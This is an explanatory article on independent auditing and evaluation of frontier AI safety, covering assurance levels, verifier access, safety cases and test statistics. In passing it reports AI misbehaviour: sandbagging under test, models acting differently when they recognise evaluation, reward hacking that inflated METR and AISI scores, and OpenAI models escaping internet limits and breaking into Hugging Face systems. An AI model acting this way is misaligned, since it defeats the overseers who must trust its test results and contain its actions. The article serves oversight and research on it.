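# Independent verification of AI safety: methods, market and adoption

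## What independent verification means and who relies on it

Independent verification of AI safety means that someone other than an AI developer checks whether the developer's safety claims are true, using evidence the developer does not control. A developer is a company that trains an AI model. A safety claim is a falsifiable statement about a model, a product built on it or the developer. Verification matters most for the most capable general-purpose models, because many other organisations build on them while the companies that sell them still do most of the safety testing.

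Other industries adopted outside checks long ago, often after a disaster. The United States began requiring approval of medicines before sale after a toxic drug killed more than 100 people in 1937. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems still get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. Several co-authors work for organisations that carry out such checks, so they have a stake in the argument.

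### The model, the system and the company

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can do a wide variety of tasks in different contexts. Brundage and colleagues count such a model as "frontier" if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. A model's weights are the numerical parameters that training adjusts. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions, so theft of weights is a safety matter as well as a commercial one.

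Customers usually use a model as part of a system, which also includes software, standing instructions, filters that screen requests and replies, and tools such as a web browser. The same weights can be harmless in one system and dangerous in another, for instance when a developer gives selected customers a version with fewer filters. The developer's staff decide what to test, who may handle the weights and when to release. Harm can start inside the company even if no product is on sale, since developers also use their newest models internally. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for examining one component and drawing a conclusion about the whole. For example, testing only the model does not show whether an employee could steal the weights.

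### Verifiers, relying parties and overseers

A verifier is any outside body that checks a developer's safety claims, whether it is called an auditor, evaluator or assessor. Research groups such as METR and Apollo Research do this work, as do government testing institutes and commercial assessment firms.

A relying party is someone who acts on the verifier's conclusion, and what they need from it varies. Desai (2026), who heads a firm that sells such assessments, writes in the opinion article *Schellman CEO* that an executive choosing an AI supplier needs the assessor's name and qualifications and a list of the safeguards covered and skipped. An insurer needs figures it can compare across companies to set a premium. A business that deploys a model may want a record that it took reasonable care, in case it later has to show this in court. The assessed company's own board also relies on the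 conclusion, and can read the full report when the public gets a redacted one.

Somebody also has to check the verifiers. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit corporation that Congress established in 2002, oversees financial auditors. It sets auditing standards, inspects audit firms and disciplines them for misconduct. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI, which would need government approval for its standards and could revoke a verifier's accreditation.

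### Why outsiders cannot judge for themselves

Suppose two developers announce that their models resist misuse, but one spent months testing and repairing its safeguards and the other spent an afternoon. A hospital choosing between them cannot tell them apart, so it has no reason to pay more for the careful developer's product. The careful developer's extra spending then brings in no sales, while its rival makes the same claim for less. Economists call this adverse selection, and Brundage and colleagues expect it in frontier AI markets wherever safety practices stay hidden. Incentives inside each company add to the problem, because the people who judge whether a model is too risky to release work for a business that gains from releasing it early.

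Publishing everything would only partly solve the problem. Some details are trade secrets, and others would help attackers. For example, an attacker could use a full description of a filter to get past it, and developers already withhold parts of their analysis of how someone might use a model to make chemical or biological weapons. What they do publish often takes an expert to interpret, and it rarely shows the exact conditions of a test or whether the company softened an unwelcome finding. A verifier examines the confidential evidence under an agreement and publishes a conclusion that others can use without seeing the evidence.

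The reader then has to trust the verifier. If anyone may act as an auditor, the careless developer can hire a lenient one, and the hospital will have two favourable reports but still be unable to tell which developer is careful. Desai raises this objection to the safety accord that six companies reached with the White House in September 2026. The accord calls for outside assessment but does not define who may do it or what independence requires. Desai's firm would profit from stricter rules on who qualifies, but the objection is still valid, because a report separates careful developers from careless ones only if a careless developer would have trouble getting a good one.

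### Evaluation, audit, certification and accreditation

In *Assessing AI*, a study for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil-liberties group, Bogen (2025) warns that terms such as auditing, evaluation and assurance are losing their meaning because writers use them interchangeably.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, and it produces a measurement, such as "the model solved 40 of 100 hacking exercises". An audit checks claims and practices against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Under ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a general vocabulary for such work from two international standards bodies, the criteria must exist before the audit begins. The 40 solved exercises can therefore become an audit finding only if someone has already set a limit on how many are acceptable. Brundage and colleagues ask more of a frontier AI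 audit, including deep access to non-public information, and propose a four-step scale of AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence its conclusion deserves.

Certification is a formal statement that a system or company met a named standard. Accreditation is formal recognition that a verifier is competent and impartial. ISO's *Conformity assessment*, a guide for the public, explains that outside certification bodies issue certificates and ISO itself does not. A certificate's meaning depends on the standard it names. ISO/IEC 27001, a common standard in business, covers how an organisation manages information security, so a company could be certified to it while selling a chatbot that gives dangerous advice. A certificate is also not a legal guarantee.

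Checks also differ by who performs them:

- A first-party check is one that the provider of a product carries out on its own product.
- A second-party check comes from someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a buyer inspecting a supplier.
- A third-party check comes from someone who is independent of the provider and has no user interest.

In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, a regulator acting for consumers counts as a second party, although writers on AI usually call government testing "third-party". A consultant who acts for the provider and under its control is doing a first-party check, regardless of whose name is on the report.

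Who controls an assessment is hard to judge from outside. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI says it offers to pay its assessors, never makes payment depend on the result, and reviews their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. The accompanying contract extracts require OpenAI's written approval before publication and do not limit its grounds for refusal. Bogen suggests asking who decides which systems the inquiry covers, which questions the assessor may ask, and whether the findings are published. By that test, an outside group working on OpenAI's terms is more independent than the developer's own staff but less independent than an assessor who can publish without permission.

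### Five kinds of safety claim

Safety claims about frontier AI fall into five kinds, and evidence that settles one kind of claim may be irrelevant to the others.

Some claims concern what a model can do, such as "this model cannot bring a motivated novice materially closer to carrying out dangerous biological work". Before releasing ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI asked a panel of specialists to assess claims about such "novice uplift". The specialists tried their own scenarios from start to finish on a version of the model that answers any request, harmful or not, and scored how useful its guidance would be to a novice and to an expert like themselves. Their scores for novices are informed judgements, which are weaker evidence than a trial with real novices.

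Other claims concern how a model tends to behave, for example "this model does not deliberately underperform when it is under test". Such underperformance is called sandbagging. OpenAI gave several outside groups access to its models' written reasoning steps because the answers alone might not reveal it. Tendencies are harder to establish than abilities because they can change with the audience. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports an August 2026 experiment by the non-profit laboratory Transluce, which kept the tasks fixed and varied only who the user appeared to be. Models gave somewhat more cautious answers to apparent employees of AI companies. The effect was small on average, but it is a problem for any verifier whom a model might take for an insider.

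A developer might claim that its model, with safeguards on, refuses to help write working attack software. To check this, a verifier needs the model both with and without the safeguards. OpenAI has supplied both versions to outside testers in cybersecurity and biology. The version without safeguards shows what the model can do, and the difference between the two shows how much the safeguards prevent. Without that comparison, a model too weak to write the software would pass even if its safeguards did nothing.

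Security claims are about a model's weights and data, for example that nobody outside a named group of staff can copy the weights. The evidence for such a claim comes from access records, the set-up of the company's computers and attempts by hired specialists to break in, since questioning the model cannot settle it.

The last kind of claim is that the company follows its own rules. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. These documents describe how a developer plans to manage risks as its models grow more capable. A company might claim, for example, that it completed every test its framework requires before it released a model, and a verifier can check this against dated records and staff interviews. A company with an undemanding framework could pass easily, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues want auditors to measure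 practices against regulations and industry best practice as well.

### Turning a vague claim into a checkable one

"Our model is safe" belongs to none of these kinds, and a verifier can do nothing with it. It leaves open which version the developer means, in whose hands, against which danger and for how long. If something goes wrong, the developer can always reply that it meant something else. An invented example shows what a checkable version might look like:

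> Version 3.2 of the assistant, as sold to business customers with its standard filters on, gave usable instructions for fewer than 5 of 500 requests for help making a biological weapon. In November 2026, outside specialists wrote the requests, tried up to ten rewordings of each and judged the replies. The finding expires on 31 May 2027, or earlier if the developer changes the model, the filters or the tools.

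The version number matters because developers often update a system without letting outside assessors re-examine it. The conditions show how hard the testers tried, and ten rewordings are weak evidence of how the system would hold up against an attacker who tries a thousand. The threshold of five has to be set before the test, as Bogen recommends, because a developer that has already seen twelve failures can decide that twelve is acceptable. The expiry date reflects a warning from Brundage and colleagues that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

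Even a perfect score would leave some doubt. A system that fails on 0.6% of relevant requests would still show no failures in a random sample of 500 about one time in twenty (0.994^500 ≈ 0.05). Real attackers also look for requests that work rather than choosing at random.

The claim is in the past tense because ISO/IEC reserve "verification" for claims about events that have already happened or results already obtained, and use "validation" for whether a claim about future use is plausible. A verifier can confirm the number of failures, but a claim that the number would stay low until May is a forecast that depends on nobody finding a new way to cause them.

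A more precise finding also tells a relying party about less, and a customer may mistake it for a general endorsement. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026) cites New York City's 2021 requirement for audits of AI hiring tools as a warning, because its scope appears to have been too narrow to change much of what employers do.

### From early external testing to formal verification

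OpenAI has supported outside evaluation of unreleased models since GPT-4, which it launched in 2023. In July of that year, seven American companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Some of these called for third-party oversight, but the journalists O'Brien and Miller noted that they did not detail who would do the auditing. Government institutes in Britain and the United States later tested models before release and found problems that developers then fixed. But Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user, and their assessments were one-off snapshots. Testing was also getting harder because models had become better at telling a test from real use, as Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026.

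The push for formal arrangements gathered speed during 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June, included a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protections. By September, proposals ranged from audits of particular uses to government approval before release. They included independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that would certify models against set requirements. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access close to that of its staff. The White House accord followed on 29 September. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. In early December the six companies,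 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place a month later. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

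## How much access a verifier needs and how much confidence it buys

One auditor might spend three weeks sending questions to a single model, while another spends a year reading a developer's internal records and interviewing its staff. Both could report that they found no serious problems, and a reader would not know how far to trust either. Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026 so that audit reports could state, on a common scale, how much confidence their findings deserve.

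The level reflects how much confidence an audit's findings deserve, not how safe the company is. An AAL-3 audit could establish with high confidence that a developer's safeguards are very poor. Each higher level takes more time, staff and access, because the auditor directly checks what an auditor at the level below would take on trust.

### The four assurance levels

The table shows the proposal as of January 2026. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model or its safeguards fail. The bottom row gives the proposal's estimate of when each level would become feasible, assuming investment in the necessary methods.

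| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | Queries to several versions of a system, with filters on or off; some internal documents | Some internal model data; samples of training and testing logs; detailed safety documents; staff across several functions | Full internals of all models; training data; any process or decision | Tamper-evident records of all computing; facilities at short notice; several independently chosen audit teams |
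| Methods | Private tests for dangerous abilities; limited red-teaming; interviews with key staff | Rerunning a sample of the company's tests; extensive red-teaming; comparing policies with decision records | Automated monitoring of models and computing; review of major decisions as they happen | Hardware checks; unannounced inspections; rewards for whistleblowers |
| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas sampled | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
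| Cannot detect | Abilities that take sophisticated methods to bring out; undisclosed systems; intentional concealment | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; compromised hardware supply chains | Completely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |
| Estimated cost | $300,000–$600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
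| Forecast readiness | Already feasible | Early to mid 2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

A sample conclusion in the paper shows how narrow an AAL-1 finding is. After testing a system for three weeks through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model, a hypothetical auditor reports that "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". The system might still assist occasionally or help with known attacks, and the company might use a more capable model internally. A more skilled tester with three months might also have found more capabilities. The paper's sample conclusion for AAL-2 is a positive finding that the auditor reproduced the company's own capability tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure for this deployment.

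AAL-1 and AAL-2 are meant to catch mistakes and sloppiness, and both assume that the company is not actively deceiving its auditor. AAL-3 drops most of that assumption, but Brundage and colleagues say that a very sceptical party, one who expects the company to cheat whenever it can, would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high. AAL-4 is designed for such a party and borrows from arms-control treaty verification. One use the authors have in mind is checking a future agreement between the United States and China on minimum safety standards.

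The main obstacle at the upper levels is making sure the auditor has seen everything. An auditor can examine every document it receives and still not know what the company held back. Small acts can also matter a great deal, such as an employee switching off a safety feature in seconds or carrying a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. The paper proposes rewards for whistleblowers and "compute accounting", which means matching a company's computing hardware against the uses it declares. A large hidden training run would then show up as unexplained hardware use.

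Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They concede that an AAL-1 engagement would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other industries.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

A verifier with black-box access can send requests to a model and read the replies, sometimes with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words. White-box access covers the weights and everything computed from them, and also allows fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. These definitions broadly follow *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), a taxonomy of the access outside evaluators can receive.

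Deeper access lets a verifier find things that a model's replies alone may not reveal. If a model gives a dangerous answer in 3% of attempts, a tester who makes twenty attempts will miss it more than half the time (0.97^20 ≈ 0.54). A tester who can read the model's word probabilities can estimate such small chances with far fewer attempts. A tester who can fine-tune the model can check whether a little extra training restores an ability that safety training suppressed. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need white-box access because a deceptive model that recognises a test could behave well until it is released. Apollo Research runs such evaluations and would benefit from this access, but experiments with model internals give its argument some independent support.

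The three labels are inexact. The glossary in Brundage and colleagues' paper lists reasoning steps and logits, the raw scores behind word probabilities, as examples of grey-box access, but their description of AAL-1 puts the same two items alongside black-box access. Charnock and colleagues treat reasoning steps as black-box and probabilities as grey-box. A contract for "grey-box access" could therefore lead to a dispute, so it should list each item the verifier will receive.

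Access to a model is also of limited use without information about the model and time to test it. A verifier who knows which tests the developer has already run can look for what they missed. Time is often short. Charnock and colleagues point out that Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, says that leading evaluators, including the US government's testing centre, lack the time and access for rigorous tests.

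Documents may not be enough either. Interviews can reveal, for example, that staff routinely skip a step that the written procedure requires. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor given a million documents can achieve no more than an auditor given none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. The AAL scale partly answers this objection, because even AAL-1 includes interviews with key staff, and AAL-2 extends them to the safety, security, policy and product teams.

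### Sharing secrets with a verifier

Developers have reasons to limit access other than hiding bad results. An outsider can use a model's word probabilities to work out its size and parts of its design, and a dishonest evaluator could use an unrestricted model to plan a cyberattack. An evaluator who works for several developers may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators also need to protect their unpublished test questions. If a developer obtains them, it can train its next model on the answers, and a high score then means little. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to view, keep or train on a verifier's questions without consent. They also suggest planting "canary" text among the questions. If a later model can reproduce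 that text, it has probably trained on the test.

Most of the practical ways to limit the risk of leaks when a verifier sees confidential information come from other industries. A verifier can read sensitive files in a supervised room at the developer's offices and leave without copies. It can also work on a monitored laptop owned by the developer, using a temporary account that opens only the files the job requires and expires when the job ends. The developer logs every file opened so it can investigate a leak. Companies negotiating a merger already use "clean teams", people who see the other side's confidential information but take no part in decisions where it would give them an unfair advantage. A lead auditor can also divide the work so that no single specialist sees everything.

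Nondisclosure agreements add a legal penalty for leaks, but a broad one can also stop the public from learning about a serious problem. A restricted agreement protects only specified kinds of information, such as the model's architecture or the details of a security flaw, and lets the verifier publish its conclusions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving the developer a narrow right to remove sensitive details while the evaluator keeps editorial control. The evaluator would also tell readers whether the removed passages matter to the conclusion.

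A developer may still refuse a request, but Charnock, Williams and colleagues say it should then give the evaluator its specific reason. Brundage and colleagues go further and say that if a company refuses without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditing standards allow. Otherwise the company could improve its result by withholding the worst evidence.

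### Four ways a correct finding can mislead

Brundage and colleagues describe four kinds of abstraction error, in which a correct finding about one part of a company misleads readers about the whole. The examples here are invented.

- Portfolio blindness comes from examining only the most visible or best-behaved system. An auditor finds that a developer's public chatbot is well protected, but the company's researchers use a stronger model with no filters and permission to run code on internal servers.
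- Configuration drift occurs when the system changes after the test. An auditor tests an assistant in March, and in April the developer connects it to users' email accounts. The weights are identical, but a malicious message can now trick the assistant into forwarding private files.
- Non-compositional safety means that safe parts can form an unsafe whole. A model refuses to write a complete attack program in a chat. The developer then builds it into an agent that splits large jobs into small tasks, and the model writes each harmless-looking piece without seeing what the pieces add up to.
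- Boundary mismatch is strong protection in one place and weak protection in another. An auditor confirms that no outsider can get past the login controls on a developer's public service. The weights, however, sit on a poorly guarded research server where a thief could copy them.

Portfolio blindness became a practical concern in 2026. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recount how OpenAI models, during internal testing, got around limits on their internet access and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Even a flawless audit of OpenAI's public products would have given no warning of this. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta with disclosing such incidents but adds that outsiders had no way to discover, reproduce or verify them.

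These errors are the main reason the AAL framework calls for auditing the company rather than the model. Brundage makes the same case in *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026). Auditing a whole company takes longer and makes it easier to miss something, so Brundage and colleagues want each report to list the assumptions that must hold for its findings to represent the company. An AAL-1 report would have to list many. An AAL-2 auditor can remove one by confirming that the system it tested is the one customers use. One possible tool for this is attestation, in which hardware produces a signed statement about the software it is running.

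### Safety cases and how a verifier tests them

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe. Engineers in safety-critical industries use them to show how many separate facts add up to one conclusion. A simplified case for releasing a chatbot might look like this:

> The main claim is that releasing version 3.2 will not give novices meaningful help in building a biological weapon. Three claims support it: the filters block at least 99% of dangerous requests; staff detect and ban users who keep trying, usually within an hour; and nobody outside a small team can copy the weights and run the model without filters.

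A verifier can test each numbered claim. To test the filters, it reruns a sample of the developer's tests and writes new requests designed to get through. To test the bans, it picks user accounts from the logs itself, because the developer could otherwise choose the ones it responded to fastest. To test the security of the weights, it compares the official list of people with access against the server's records and hires specialists to try to steal the weights. It also asks for every test run, including abandoned ones, in case the developer reported only the best.

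All three claims could be true while the main claim is false. A filter that blocks 99% of requests lets through one in a hundred, so a patient attacker might get an answer well before the hour is up. The case also leaves out any customers who receive a version without filters. The verifier therefore has to ask what else must be true for the conclusion to follow, and which ways of causing harm the developer never considered.

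The evidence may also support a weaker claim than the one the developer draws from it. *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?*, a paper on a personal website, gives the example of an AI agent that goes through 10,000 tests without leaking confidential data. Those tests show only that no leak occurred under the conditions tested, not that the agent will not leak data in real use, let alone that it cannot. A leak rate of 0.03% could go unnoticed in 10,000 tests, yet at a million requests a day it would mean around 300 leaks. To claim that a leak is impossible, the developer would need a different kind of safeguard, such as never giving the agent access to the data.

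At AAL-1, the auditor sees an overview of the safeguards and mostly relies on what the company tells it. At AAL-2, it verifies most or all parts of the safety case, and at AAL-3, it directly verifies every part that matters to the conclusion.

### Why findings need an expiry condition

A fixed date is the simplest expiry condition for a certification, but tracking changes to the system is more reliable. A developer could replace a model the day after an audit, and the certification would stay valid for months after the audited model was gone. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that each certification list the facts it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the system. If any of these changed materially, the certification would be flagged or downgraded until the auditor reviewed the system again.

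How often a check is needed depends on how fast the thing being checked changes. Governance and safety culture change slowly, so a thorough review once or twice a year may be enough. A training run, a release or a serious incident needs its own review. Filters and model behaviour can change at any hour, so only automated monitoring can keep up with them.

Financial auditors have thresholds for deciding whether an error in the accounts is large enough to matter, but there is not yet an accepted equivalent for deciding which changes to an AI system are material. If every adjustment to a filter cancelled a certificate, customers would soon ignore the warnings, but if only a new model cancelled it, the email connection in the example above would go unexamined. A finding can also go out of date when the developer changes nothing, because someone may publish a new way around the safeguards, so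 a fixed end date is useful even if the auditor is monitoring for changes.

### The 2026 forecast and what happened

By early December 2026, no developer or verifier appeared to have published an audit labelled AAL-2. The forecast by Brundage and colleagues could still be right, because they predicted when such audits would be feasible, not when someone would complete one. They also made the forecast conditional on investment in standard methods and in ways to protect trade secrets.

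The closest attempts were much shorter than AAL-2 requires. In March 2026 one staff member of the evaluator METR spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. According to Charnock, Williams and colleagues, the investigators could not query the model involved or directly examine relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they delegated substantial analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

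These 2026 engagements fit poorly on the AAL scale, because depth, breadth and duration all increase together from one level to the next. The investigators got closer to a developer's live internal operations than AAL-1 provides for, but they had less time and a narrower brief than AAL-2 requires.

Longer arrangements began in the autumn. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Either arrangement could produce something like an AAL-2 audit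 if it lasts for months and covers company practices broadly, but in early December neither had run for two months.

Progress was also uneven across the industry. In July, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, was still recommending in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that Google DeepMind establish an independent audit. That month Illinois became the first American state to require third-party audits of AI models, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). A legal duty creates demand for auditors, but not the common methods that the forecast depended on. Krywko reported in September that no standard yet defined a rigorous audit. AAL-2 also calls for accredited auditors, but Brundage and colleagues were still recommending that someone create the accreditation programme.

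### Doubts about the costs and the authors' interests

The cost figures are estimates that the authors describe as having "very high uncertainty". They are also hard to compare, because an AAL-1 audit covers one system for a short time, while AAL-3 oversight is continuous. A developer that released six major systems in a year and bought an AAL-1 audit for each would pay between $1.8 million and $3.6 million. That could approach the price of AAL-3 oversight but would give much less confidence about the company as a whole.

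Staffing could raise audit costs. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise matching every role on the development team, and that it cannot audit a role for which it has no counterpart. Brundage and colleagues would let a lead auditor hire specialists for each engagement, which avoids employing them all permanently but does not increase the supply of experts. They expect automation to lower some costs, but say auditors may spend the savings on more thorough testing as the risks grow.

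Some of the paper's co-authors work for would-be auditors, and others come from the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance business that could use the results. According to The Decoder, that company and employees of leading AI developers help fund AVERI, the non-profit behind the paper. In Brundage, *The Launch of AVERI*, AVERI describes itself as a think tank that plans pilot audits but does not aim to become the industry's auditor. These interests are a reason to check the paper's cost estimates and recommended levels against outside evidence. They matter less for its account of abstraction errors, which readers can judge for themselves.

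### Alternative frameworks and wider criticism

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues grade access rather than confidence in their January 2026 taxonomy. Access Level 1 combines black-box access with minimal information and may suit a minor update. Level 2 combines grey-box access with substantial information and is for releases with a significant jump in ability. Level 3 combines white-box access with comprehensive information and is for cases such as a step change in ability or a release decision that depends on the evaluation. They match the levels to three standards of "appropriate" access that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets but leaves vague.

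This scale is easier to apply because anyone can check whether a contract grants access to the weights, while "moderate assurance" is a judgement. However, it covers only tests for dangerous abilities, not examinations of a company's security or decision-making. A high access level also does not guarantee a reliable conclusion, because a verifier with excellent access can still do poor work. A report could usefully give both the access the verifier had and the confidence the verifier claims as a result.

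Another approach relies less on private access. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, calls for public, standardised testing tools that include formal reasoning checks. Taylor established the US government's AI testing centre and now runs an AI company. The article draws on mathematics, where an AI system can supply a proof that others check without trusting its developer. Public tests would also let small companies and academics take part. But developers can train their models on published questions, and a formal check needs a precise statement to prove, such as "this program never divides by zero". The claim "this model gives no meaningful help to a terrorist" is not precise enough. Public tests would also have missed the 2026 break-ins, which involved models that outsiders could not use.

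The Center for Democracy & Technology warns that a badly built assessment system could neglect the harms that most affect people and do more to protect AI companies than the public. The AAL proposal partly addresses this concern, since it covers emotional dependence on chatbots and the encouragement of self-harm as well as weapons and cyberattacks. It deliberately excludes wider effects such as job losses, and it does not cover businesses that use someone else's model. A bank's biased lending tool could therefore cause serious harm even if the developer of the underlying model had passed an AAL-3 audit.

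Developers can also use access to put pressure on evaluators. A reply to the online essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* rejects its complaint about staff moving between evaluators and developers, arguing that expertise is rare. The reply takes more seriously the worry that evaluators may keep quiet for fear of losing access to models. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether even Anthropic's new terms will create meaningful oversight. The AAL framework requires more independence at each level, and from AAL-3 someone other than the audited company must pay the auditor. Most current work belongs at AAL-1, which has the lightest requirements.

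Nobody has measured how much confidence each assurance level deserves. The lists of what an AAL-2 audit can and cannot detect are expert judgements, and Brundage and colleagues call their descriptions of the levels preliminary. Researchers could test these judgements by planting known faults in a mock developer's systems and records, then counting how many each kind of audit finds. Brundage and colleagues suggest a simpler check, in which a second auditor repeats an audit with the same access. If the two auditors often disagreed, the method would justify less confidence than the stated level implies.

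## Testing how a model behaves

Outside evaluators mostly give a model tasks and record what it does, which requires only black-box access. A score such as "solved 12 of 40 tasks" depends on the model, the tools it had, how long it could work and what counted as solved, so scores from different evaluations can be hard to compare.

### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a developer says its new model cannot break into a small company's network without human help, and an outside verifier agrees to test the claim. Real evaluators face the same choices as this verifier.

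The verifier must first decide what kind of claim it is testing. OpenAI's guidance *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) distinguishes capability claims, safeguard claims and comparisons, which rank models tested under the same conditions.

The developer here has made a capability claim, so the verifier should switch the filters off and give the model every advantage a capable user would have. To make a comparison, it would instead keep the conditions fixed. The evaluator METR does this when it estimates "time horizons", the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. When METR enlarged its set of tasks and changed its testing software, it retested models to keep the scores comparable.

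The verifier then chooses tasks. To test hacking ability, it might build five cyber ranges (simulated networks) and hide a protected file in each. The ranges should be new to avoid contamination, which happens when a model has seen the answers in training or looks them up during the test. Someone should also solve each range by the intended route before the model tries it. A missing file can make a task impossible, and an answer key left in a folder can make it trivial.

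The harness is the software, tools and settings that surround a model during a test. A model only produces text, so the harness runs the commands that the model writes and returns the results. On a long job, the record of past steps can outgrow the amount of text the model can process at once, so some harnesses use "compaction", which replaces the record with a summary. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 performed better on its cyber ranges when the harness did this. A verifier whose harness lacked compaction would have underestimated the model because of limits in the verifier's own software. OpenAI now asks evaluators to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its own coding product. OpenAI has a commercial interest in Codex, but users are likely to have such tools, so a test without them could understate what the model can do in practice.

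Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability. The verifier tries different instructions and tools, lets the model retry, and gives it a large budget of tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) raised the budget on one cyber range from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI recommends describing such a score as a lower bound on ability, because nobody knows where the improvement would have stopped.

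A low success rate can still matter if attempts are cheap. If each attempt costs $50 and 2% succeed, an attacker pays about $2,500 per success. This is why OpenAI wants reports to include the expected cost of a success wherever evaluators can measure it. When evaluators test a claim about safeguards, their budget should match that of the attacker in the claim, because they will miss weaknesses if they spend too little and overstate them if they spend far more than the attacker could.

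Models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may solve a task once and fail it the next time. The verifier therefore runs each of the five ranges 40 times, each from a clean copy. It fixes the number of runs in advance so that it cannot stop when the results happen to look good.

Software can check whether the model reached the file, but people must read some of the records to see how it got there. A model may exploit a flaw in the test instead of doing the work, which evaluators call reward hacking. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers removed the successes that came from reward hacking. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The verifier should also count refusals, since a model that declines a task may still be able to do it.

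The verifier's conclusion might read:

In November 2026, version 3.2 reached the protected file in 6 of 200 runs on five simulated networks with no human defenders. Its filters were off, and each run could use up to 100 million tokens. This total excludes two runs in which the model exploited a mistake in the set-up. Success was still rising at the largest token budget.

Six successes are enough to show that the developer's claim is false for networks like these. They do not show how often the model would succeed against staff who notice an intruder and respond. Others may dispute the decision to exclude two runs, so the report gives the number excluded. Common rules for such reports are recent. An international network of government institutes completed its first best-practice guidance in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*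 (2026).

### How many clean trials a claim needs

Even if the model had failed all 200 runs, the developer would have had evidence only for a much weaker claim than that a break-in was impossible.

Let p be the chance that the dangerous outcome occurs in any one trial, and assume that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no such outcome in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

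(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 clean trials, the bound is 3/300, which supports a claim of "under 1%". With 200, it is 1.5%.

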